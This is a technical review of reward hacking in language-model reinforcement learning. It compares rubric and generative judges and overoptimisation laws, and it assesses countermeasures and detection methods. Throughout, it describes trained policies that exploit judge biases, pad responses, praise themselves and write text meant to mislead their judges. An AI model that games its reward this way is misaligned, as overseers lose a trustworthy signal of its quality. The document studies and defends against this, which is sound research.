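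No judge scores the responses in this last stage, so the final model isn't rewarded for finding new ways to exploit one, but it can still inherit exploits from the specialists. If the writing specialist has learned to leave out its doubts because the judge prefers confident answers, the final model learns to do the same. Training the specialists separately lets developers examine each one before the final model learns from it, and stop training a writing model after a few hundred steps while a maths model continues for thousands. DeepSeek doesn't say whether it does this.

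### Whether the division still holds

| Report | Tasks with a learned reward | Protection against hacking | Evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, April 2025 | None; judge tested separately | Repeated judgements, filter | Accuracy on fixed responses |
| Qwen3, May 2025 | Free-form answers, open-ended requests | Rules where possible | Results for the trained model |
| MiniMax-M1, June 2025 | General requests | Monitoring of length, recalibration of the judge | Description of length bias |
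| *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, July 2025 | Open-ended requests, some instructions, factual support | Prescriptive rubrics, hack-check, updated critic | Results for the finished model |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, December 2025 | General requests, some search tasks | None stated for the judge | Results for the finished model |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, February 2026 | General requests; extra qualities in agent tasks | Several rubrics | Results for the finished model |
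| *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 | Tasks that are hard to verify | Rubrics, joint training of judge and policy | Robustness stated, not measured |

In their later reports, DeepSeek and Moonshot still use rules to decide whether a maths answer or a program is correct, even though their generative judges are much stronger than the reward models of 2024. R1's training already used a learned reward for general requests, so the return to learned rewards was mostly a change in the type of model and in how much the developers relied on it.

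Agent tasks have become harder to divide into those that suit rule-based rewards and those that need a generative reward model, because a single response can need both. A search report, for example, contains facts that a program can check along with explanations that it can't. Moonshot uses both kinds of reward for such tasks in K2.5, while DeepSeek's artificial environments avoid the problem by including only what a program can check.

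Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek kept training against preference rewards short as a precaution, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *DeepSeek-V4* report no such limit for their generative judges. Better judges may make a limit unnecessary, but their published accuracy was measured on fixed responses rather than during training. Huang and colleagues had already seen a more accurate checker fail in training when a less accurate one did not.

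Letting the policy judge itself, as in K2 and V4, makes such a failure harder to see. A separate, fixed judge gives the same response about the same score throughout training, but when the judge changes with the policy, a rising reward may mean that the responses are better or that the judge has become more lenient. Suppose the average reward rises from 0.50 at step 100 to 0.75 at step 1,000. If the later judge gives the step-100 responses an average of 0.60, 0.10 of the 0.25 increase comes from the change in the judge. Developers could check for such a change by rescoring a sample of early responses throughout training, though only an independent gold score could show whether the remaining 0.15 was a real improvement.

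## Experiments on the hacking of rubric judges

DeepSeek and Moonshot published no measurements of how well their rubric judges resisted reward hacking during training. In 2026, several research groups measured this on smaller models. They had no correct answers to check against, so they scored the same responses with a second, stronger judge not used in training.

### Measuring with two judges

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using rubrics that averaged almost 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses during training. Every 20 steps, the models also answered questions from a separate benchmark, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers against the same rubrics, with Claude's marks serving as the gold score. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini,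 so it is affordable for occasional checks but not for judging every training response.

On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's scores from Claude and GPT-4o-mini both rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Yang and colleagues also counted the criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met and Claude did not. Between steps 400 and 600, these averaged 40.4% of all criteria in medicine and 37.3% in science.

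A constant bias in either judge can't explain this pattern. Suppose GPT-4o-mini always scores 20 points too high and Claude 10 points too low. If true quality rises from 40 to 50, GPT-4o-mini's score rises from 60 to 70 and Claude's from 30 to 40, so the gap stays at 30. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret only the change in the gap, because constant biases affect its size.

A constant error rate in the gold judge can widen the gap between its scores and the training judge's even without hacking. Suppose the training judge is accurate and the gold judge misses 30% of the criteria that a response meets. If true quality doubles from 40% to 80%, the gold score rises from 28% to 56% and the gap grows from 12 to 24 points. Both scores still rise, so a gold score that falls while the training judge's score rises is much stronger evidence of hacking than a widening gap alone.

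Even that evidence depends on the gold judge's errors staying stable as the policy changes. If the policy adopts a style that Claude marks down, its score from Claude can fall without a loss of quality. If both judges have the same weakness, the policy can exploit it without opening a gap between their scores.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 individual verdicts in each field. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3, averaged over passes and fails. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The stronger judges were closer to the experts but still often disagreed with them.

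### Planting a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of the response, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is noise. The researchers define hacking as a rise in the average of $B$ during training without a rise in true quality. An ordinary judge gives only the sum, so they added a bias of their own. One judge scored each response against the rubric, a second detected a chosen feature, and any response with that feature earned a bonus of 0.5. This bonus was large, since they counted a task as completed when the first judge's score exceeded 0.5.

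The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets with each of four biases, using Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They counted hacking as having begun once the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Start of hacking, instruction following | Start of hacking, medical questions |
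|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Good wishes to the user | None | Step 68 |
| A particular format | Step 301 | None |
| Praise for the response itself | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The policy found a bias sooner if the feature that the judge favored already tended to appear in successful responses. Over the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise in a successful response were about half the odds in an unsuccessful one, so learning to do the task tended to discourage self-praise. For the biases that the policy exploited early, the odds of the feature were about equal in successful and unsuccessful responses. On each dataset, the order of these odds ratios matched the order in which hacking began, though there were only six runs.

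Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. The format bias spread more slowly, probably because the format was hard for the policy to produce. When told to use it, Qwen3-4B succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Hacking also reduced performance on the task itself. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. The judge without the planted bias is still a language model with its own biases, so its score isn't a direct measure of $r_{\text{true}}$. Unlike a comparison of two ordinary judges, though, the experiment shows when a policy finds one known flaw.

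### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much a more accurate judge helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and kept everything else the same. On ordinary medical responses, GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked 10.3% of criteria as met, while GPT-OSS-120B did so for 4.8%. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three stronger judges rejected.

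With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. It also rose by about 25 points with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. All these runs used a KL coefficient of 0.01, ten times R1-Zero's, so a penalty of that size didn't prevent the policies from hacking the weaker judge.

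Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In about a third of cases, the judge accepted a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. For the washing machine request, a judge might accept "compares the cost of repair and replacement" when the response gives only the repair cost. In other cases, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied, or for a related but different point.

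A more accurate judge can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger judges compare the original model to the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

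The rubrics probably explain much of this reversal. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding material, and the responses became 2.8 times as long. The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the reversal, because judges grading without the rubric were told to rate conciseness and count false claims.

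The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept its gains on HealthBench until the end of training, so the benchmark didn't reveal the problem. Like the training reward, HealthBench uses rubrics that mostly give credit for the presence of content, and it can therefore miss the same faults.

The way developers write rubrics also affects the result. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench after training with rubrics based on reference answers, but 32.0 with rubrics written without them.

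### Larger judges and judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores, then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

Every policy learned to hack the judges that gave a score without reasoning first. Larger judges delayed the hacking and allowed a higher peak in the gold score, but the score still fell afterward. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the fall. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each request didn't either, although it raised that judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

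Judges that reasoned before scoring could also be hacked, although they had seemed to solve the problem. The one with 4 billion parameters had a lower agreement score, 85.9, but the gold scores of policies trained against it kept rising, especially quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the responses, they found that a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had stopped doing the tasks and was writing text that misled the judge. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1.

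In this case, comparing the two judges would have given a false sense of safety. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, so they may have acquired its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without those examples, the usual gap reappeared. But GPT-4.1 was also misled, even though it had no part in the training. Using a judge from another model family therefore makes a shared weakness less likely but doesn't rule it out, so people still need to read some of the responses.

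### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues proposed making the reward less predictable. In each training step, their method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random share of the criteria, keeping at least three. The reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion is kept. All 16 responses to a question face the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge already marks every criterion in one call, so the method adds no judging costs.

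Suppose two responses lead a third by the same amount, one by meeting a single criterion of weight 4 and the other by meeting four criteria of weight 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, the first lead disappears half the time and the second only one time in 16. The method therefore makes the reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion less reliable than the reward for a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation, not as a proven explanation of their results.

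The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for training without dropout and for training with about half the criteria dropped. The training reward is the score on the full rubric.

| Subject and policy size | Gold score | Gap between judges, points | Criteria wrongly marked as met | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2% → 30.1% | 40.3 → 38.4 | 40.4% → 37.2% | 98.0% → 97.6% |
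| Medicine, 4B | 23.2% → 26.2% | 46.9 → 44.4 | 47.1% → 41.2% | 96.9% → 96.8% |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3% → 16.3% | 50.0 → 52.5 | 57.6% → 55.3% | 97.2% → 96.6% |
| Science, 8B | 50.4% → 57.4% | 37.2 → 29.5 | 37.3% → 29.5% | 94.8% → 95.7% |
| Science, 4B | 41.6% → 43.7% | 46.6 → 43.2 | 46.7% → 43.4% | 96.2% → 96.8% |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4% → 37.8% | 48.1 → 43.9 | 48.3% → 44.1% | 92.7% → 92.2% |

Dropout lowered the training reward by at most 0.6 points, but most of the gap remained. In the best case, science at 8 billion parameters, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The advantage lasted when Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two passes through the data. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine lowered the gold score slightly below that of the ordinary run, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

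Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Most settings had only one run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. One run had a gold score of 26.2% and the other had 23.1%, which is about the same as the score without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which weakens the method. If three criteria all ask for a clear structure, dropping each with a 50% chance removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped or kept each group as a whole. This raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

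### Revising the reward during training

A developer can also change the rubric in response to what the policy has learned. In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent examined the latest responses and scores every five steps. It could propose changes to the criteria, to how the judge scored them or to how the scores were combined. The system then scored the same responses under the old and new versions, and adopted a change only if it corrected the fault without disturbing scores that were already sound.

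The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on writing and role-play and searched its responses for hacking patterns they had defined beforehand. The agent didn't see these definitions.

| Reward | Responses with hacking patterns, writing | Responses with hacking patterns, role-play |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubrics, two methods | 13.8% and 14.7% | 7.4% and 8.5% |
| Changing criteria, two methods | 11.0% and 10.1% | 9.6% and 8.8% |
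| EvoRS | 6.5% | 5.3% |

EvoRS was the only method that kept hacking below its starting level. It also raised the average role-play score given by three other judges, from 60.9 to 65.7, while the scores of the other four methods fell slightly. Using the final version of its reward from the start gave only 60.6, which suggests that the timing of the changes mattered as well as their content. But a search for known patterns can miss new exploits, and the final quality scores also came from language models.

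*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) instead trains a model to write new criteria after it has seen the policy's responses to a question. To favor criteria that separate the responses, the reward is highest when half of them meet a criterion and zero when all of them do. This alone would also reward trivial distinctions, so the criteria must also put a second set of responses in their known order of quality. The paper reports that updated versions of this model trained policies better than outdated ones, and that a policy trained this way increased use of WeChat's search service in tests with real users. The user tests don't depend on a judge, but they measure use rather than hacking. *EvoRubrics* (2026) also trains a rubric writer together with the policy, and its rubrics can give negative weights to known hacking patterns.

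### Which countermeasures worked, and over what range

None of these methods removed every form of hacking. Two stopped a particular form from growing in the runs tested, and others delayed or weakened it.

| Countermeasure | Result | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Larger judge without reasoning | Delayed hacking | Judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, up to 1,200 steps |
| KL penalty | Did not prevent hacking | Policies of up to 32 billion parameters |
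| Judge that reasons | Closed the gap, but the policy misled both judges | Judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, up to 1,200 steps |
| More accurate judge | Stopped the growth of wrongly credited criteria, but not the effects of incomplete rubrics | 7-billion-parameter policy, at least 450 steps |
| Random dropping of criteria | Usually reduced the decline | Policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, 600 steps; two passes through the data at 8 billion |
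| Revision of the whole reward | Kept known hacking patterns below their starting level | 4-billion-parameter policy, writing and role-play |

### Detecting hacking in time to stop

If a developer can't prevent hacking, stopping the run early limits the damage. The training reward doesn't indicate when to stop, because it was still at or near its highest at the end of every run by Mahmoud and colleagues. They proposed a signal that needs no second judge. The policy generates responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they stopped converging partway through training. In all four main runs, the probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the point where the score from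 the three stronger judges peaked.

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that searches the training records for hacking. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about the exploit and tests it with its own calculations. It sees the total reward but not the planted bonus. The best version detected hacking in all six affected runs and placed the start of the hacking within 20 steps of the reference on average. A simpler monitor that examined selected steps one at a time missed three of the six. Since all six runs contained hacking, they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it.

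## How much training a learned reward withstands

DeepSeek objected to using neural reward models in "large-scale" reinforcement learning, but *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't specify how large that is. Scale could mean the number of training steps, the number of responses scored, the computing time, or the distance between the trained policy and its starting point. The best-known formula for overoptimisation, from Gao and colleagues in 2022, uses this distance.

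### The law of overoptimisation

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the gold scores. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using PPO without a KL penalty.

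Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. The gain in gold score over the initial policy approximately follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The first term describes the early improvement, and the second describes how the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from familiar responses. The gain is largest where the slope, $a - b\log d - b$, is zero, so at $\log d = a/b - 1$.

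With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 5.0 when $\log d = 3$, a distance of about 20, and falls to zero when $\log d = 4$, a distance of about 55. The curve is fairly flat around its peak, with a gain of 4.2 at a distance of 10 and 4.5 at a distance of 30.

For any values of $a$ and $b$, the gain at $k$ times the peak distance is $k(1 - \log k)$ times the maximum. The policy has 85% of the maximum gain halfway to the peak and none at 2.7 times the peak distance. If the law holds, stopping well before the peak gives up little of the gain. Gao and colleagues also found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to steps. A run whose gold score peaks at step 300 would then lose its whole gain by about step 815. This estimate is an inference from their formula and applies only to runs like theirs.

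The law describes averages over many questions, so a single question may not follow it. For example, Gao and colleagues asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a small reward model to pick the best of $n$ responses. With 10 responses, it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored far higher, but the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

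### Larger reward models and more data

In reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the models got larger. In the example above, reducing $b$ from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from a distance of 20 to 55 and more than doubles the best gain, from 5.0 to 10.9.

R1's helpfulness model had over 200 times as many parameters as the largest reward model that Gao and colleagues trained to imitate the gold model. If the trend continued that far, R1's model should have withstood a great deal of training, yet in DeepSeek's hacking experiment, programming ability declined within 700 steps. The two results don't strictly conflict, because DeepSeek didn't measure a gold score for helpfulness. But they suggest that a large reward model doesn't guarantee a long training run.

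More preference data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely did better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Below $\log M$, more optimisation brings more gain. Beyond it, the data contain too little information to support further improvement, and the policy risks overoptimising.

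This result implies that more labels would do little to solve the problem. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful KL divergence by only about 2.3. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs, for which $\log M$ is 11.1. With 660,000 pairs it would be 13.4, and the achievable gain would rise by only about 10%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score, but a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. They tested only selecting among existing responses and reweighting them, and left policy training to future work. They also assumed that the quality of each response is independent of the others, whereas a real reward model can apply what it learned from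 one response to similar ones.

Retraining the reward model during the run should help more than adding data beforehand, because the new labels cover the responses the policy is currently producing. Gao and colleagues worked out the effect under simple assumptions. If a run of total distance $d$ is split into $k$ equal parts, with a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

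In the example, four reward models would move the peak from a distance of 20 to 80. The formula assumes that every new reward model is as useful as the first, but a survey by Wang and colleagues reports that the gains shrink with each round of retraining. The results in *DeepSeekMath* fit this pattern, since the first of its two rounds produced the larger gain.

The evidence on policy size is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less hacking with larger policies, but the lowest rate was still 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter policy with an improved reward. Rajan found the opposite on software tasks, where stronger models passed weak tests more often. A stronger policy can solve more tasks without cheating, but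 it is also better at finding ways to cheat on the rest.

The law has the same form in at least one other setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length didn't remove the decline in win rates.

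Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating the law to more capable systems. They thought their own policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the law might not hold for policies that could. The policies in the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues are closer to that kind, because they wrote text to mislead their judges.

### Checkable rewards as compute grows

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how far training can go when a program checks the answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths questions, with 768 responses per step and no KL penalty. Every 100 steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 questions held out from training. It followed the curve

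$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling. Half of the possible gain comes by $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B$ is 1, the model has 80% of the gain at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% at nine times.

The longest run lasted 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU hours. The curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second half. Gains shrink as compute increases, but the curve never turns down, unlike the curve for learned rewards.

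The ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and the choice of loss function also affected it. Other choices, including whether to divide advantages by the standard deviation, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Some methods became unstable after about 4,000 GPU hours, so a large run can fail even when its reward is sound.

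The held-out pass rate, like the reward, measures whether the final answer is correct. It would fall if the policy had memorised the training questions, but it can't reveal unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer. The result therefore shows that optimising for correct answers keeps producing them over a long run, which is what DeepSeek needed for R1-Zero.

A rule-based reward can also fail under training if it measures something other than correctness. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a rule that rewarded surface features of legal writing, such as citations and Latin terms. The reward climbed steadily while accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The rule failed because a wrong answer could score as high as a right one.

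### A judge that policies fooled within 50 steps

Gao and colleagues saw the gold score rise before it fell, but with some judges it may not rise at all. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths. A language model judged each solution without a reference answer, and the reward was based on how strongly this judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Each step used 64 responses, with no KL penalty.

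Wang defined hacking as beginning when the judge's error rate on wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, this took between 13 and 49 steps on average, or about 800 to 3,200 responses. The policies' solutions were coherent. One typical solution worked out correctly that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave it a reward of 0.82.

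No combination raised accuracy on new questions by more than 4 percentage points, averaged over runs. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge probably caused that policy's earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy did not clearly improve even with correct rewards, perhaps because the runs were short.

The outcome depended on the judge. With the weakest, a 1-billion-parameter model, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% by step 150, while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy did not change. That judge's error rate levelled off at around 50%, so the policy had stopped finding new ways to exploit it, at least during the run.

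Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibrated judge also worked without reference answers but, unlike Wang's, showed no sign of hacking over 25,600 responses. It had about 26 billion parameters and a head trained for the task, while Wang's had at most 8 billion parameters and no such training.

### When published runs turned

The table brings together runs with a recorded turning point and, for comparison, three that had none. A dash marks a missing figure.

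| Run | Reward | Policy size | Responses per step | KL penalty | Turning point | Responses by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Judge without a reference answer | 0.5B and 1.5B | 64 | None | Steps 13 to 49 | 800 to 3,200 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Process reward model, sum of step scores | Up to 7B | 512 | — | Step 25 | 13,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Process reward model, lowest step score | Up to 7B | 512 | — | Step 270 | 138,000 |
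| Yang and colleagues | Rubric judge | 8B | About 1,000 | — | Steps 200 and 240 | 200,000 to 250,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Rubric judge with a planted bias | 4B | — | — | Steps 68 to 478; none in two of eight runs | — |
| Huang and colleagues | Program and trained answer checker | 7B | 8,192 | None | Step 450 | 3.7 million |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Calibrated judge | 1.7B | 256 | — | None by step 100 | 25,600 |
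| Khatri and colleagues | Rule | 8B | 768 | None | None by step 7,400 | 5.7 million |
| R1-Zero | Rule | 671B | 512 | 0.001, with a new reference model every 400 steps | None by step 10,400 | 5.3 million |

The batch size for Yang and colleagues is inferred. They reported that 600 steps covered the data about 1.3 times, and their science dataset has 29,418 questions. That gives about 64 questions per step, with 16 responses each. The estimate for medicine assumes the same batch size.

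The turning points are not all defined the same way. In the work of Cheng, Yang and Huang and their colleagues, the turning point is when an independent measure of quality began to fall or training collapsed. For the judges without a reference answer, it is when the judge's errors rose, and for the planted biases, it is when the policy began to exploit them.

Every turning point in the table comes before step 500, whereas rules withstood thousands of steps, but the sample is biased against learned rewards. Most of these runs ended within several hundred steps, so they couldn't have shown a later failure, and researchers studying hacking choose set-ups in which they expect to find it. DeepSeek trained V3.2 for thousands of steps with a generative reward model among its rewards, but it published no gold score for that run.

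DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps, but used preference rewards for only the last 400 steps of R1's training. If the batch size stayed the same, those 400 steps covered at most 205,000 responses, including answers to reasoning questions, which were scored by rules. DeepSeek chose this length as a precaution, and the finished model showed no decline, so 400 steps isn't a measured limit on how much training the preference rewards could withstand. Most of the turning points in the table came sooner than that.

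### Why step counts don't compare cleanly

A step in one run can involve far more optimisation than a step in another, because the number of responses per step in the table varies from 64 to 8,192. An exploit that occurs in one response in 10,000 takes about 156 steps on average to appear at 64 responses per step, but only one or two at 8,192. The turning points span about a 37-fold range when measured in steps and more than a 4,000-fold range when measured in responses.

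The updates also differ in size. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth, a third of R1-Zero's. In the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also set ε, the limit in GRPO's clip function, to 10 instead of a conventional value such as 0.2. Making a good response more probable could therefore keep raising the objective until the response was 11 times as probable as before, instead of 1.2 times. DeepSeek found that a low limit hurt performance and a high one could make training unstable.

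Distance from the initial policy would be a better common measure, but the KL penalty doesn't show it. This is clearest for R1-Zero, because DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a policy can move far from its original reference over thousands of steps, and that replacing the reference balances exploration with stability.

The effect follows from the formula of Korbak and colleagues. With an initial policy $\pi_0$ and a penalty coefficient $\beta$, the ideal policy after one period is proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)$. That policy becomes the next reference, so the ideal policy after two periods is proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(2r/\beta)$. After $n$ periods it is

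$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{n\, r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the same as training once with a penalty $n$ times weaker. Suppose β is 0.1 and two responses start out equally likely, but one has a reward 0.1 higher. After one period, the higher-reward response is 2.7 times as likely as the other. After 26 periods, the number in R1-Zero's run, it is about 200 billion times as likely.

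Real training doesn't reach the ideal policy in each period, and R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001 was already too small to restrain the policy much. But the calculation shows that the penalty set no fixed limit on how far the policy could move in total. This did little harm for R1-Zero, because a policy can move a long way towards correct answers without making the rule less reliable. With a learned reward, the same resets would let the policy drift steadily towards responses outside the reward model's training data.

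KL divergence has limits as a measure of how far a policy has been optimized. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more of it than picking the best of many responses to reach the same reward, and concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare different methods. A policy can also change its wording a great deal without affecting quality, or exploit a flaw in the reward by changing only a few words. They also found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they thought this could depend on their settings.

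### A threshold or a gradual decline

The published runs don't point to a single threshold in steps, responses or distance. In Wang's experiments, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy began to fool a 3-billion-parameter judge at a KL divergence of 5.0 to 7.3, while the larger policy reached 13.5 to 15.8 before it fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge to the same extent. The distances differed by a factor of more than two even though the policies, the algorithm and the questions were similar.

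The decline takes at least two forms. With the scalar reward models of Gao and colleagues and the rubric judges of Yang and colleagues, the average gold score rose, flattened and then fell over hundreds of steps. Training with the process reward models and the trained answer checker could run smoothly and then collapse within a few updates.

The difference probably depends on the kind of flaw, although no experiment has compared the two cases directly. A rubric judge gives slightly too much credit for many things, such as headings or partly met criteria, and a policy can learn to exploit them one at a time. A checker that accepts an empty response has a single flaw that works on every question, so the exploit can spread quickly once the policy has produced it. Gao and colleagues' law is a reasonable guide to the first kind of failure, but it can't predict the second, because a smooth curve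 fitted to the early part of a run contains no sign of an exploit the policy hasn't found yet.

Reward hacking can occur without large-scale training. It began after fewer than 1,000 responses in one experiment and after 3.7 million in another. For a given reward model, a longer run makes hacking more likely because it moves the policy further from familiar responses and gives it more chances to find a rare exploit. But the quality of the reward seems to matter more than the length of training. Huang and colleagues trained the same policy on the same questions with two checkers of almost equal accuracy, and only one of the checkers failed.
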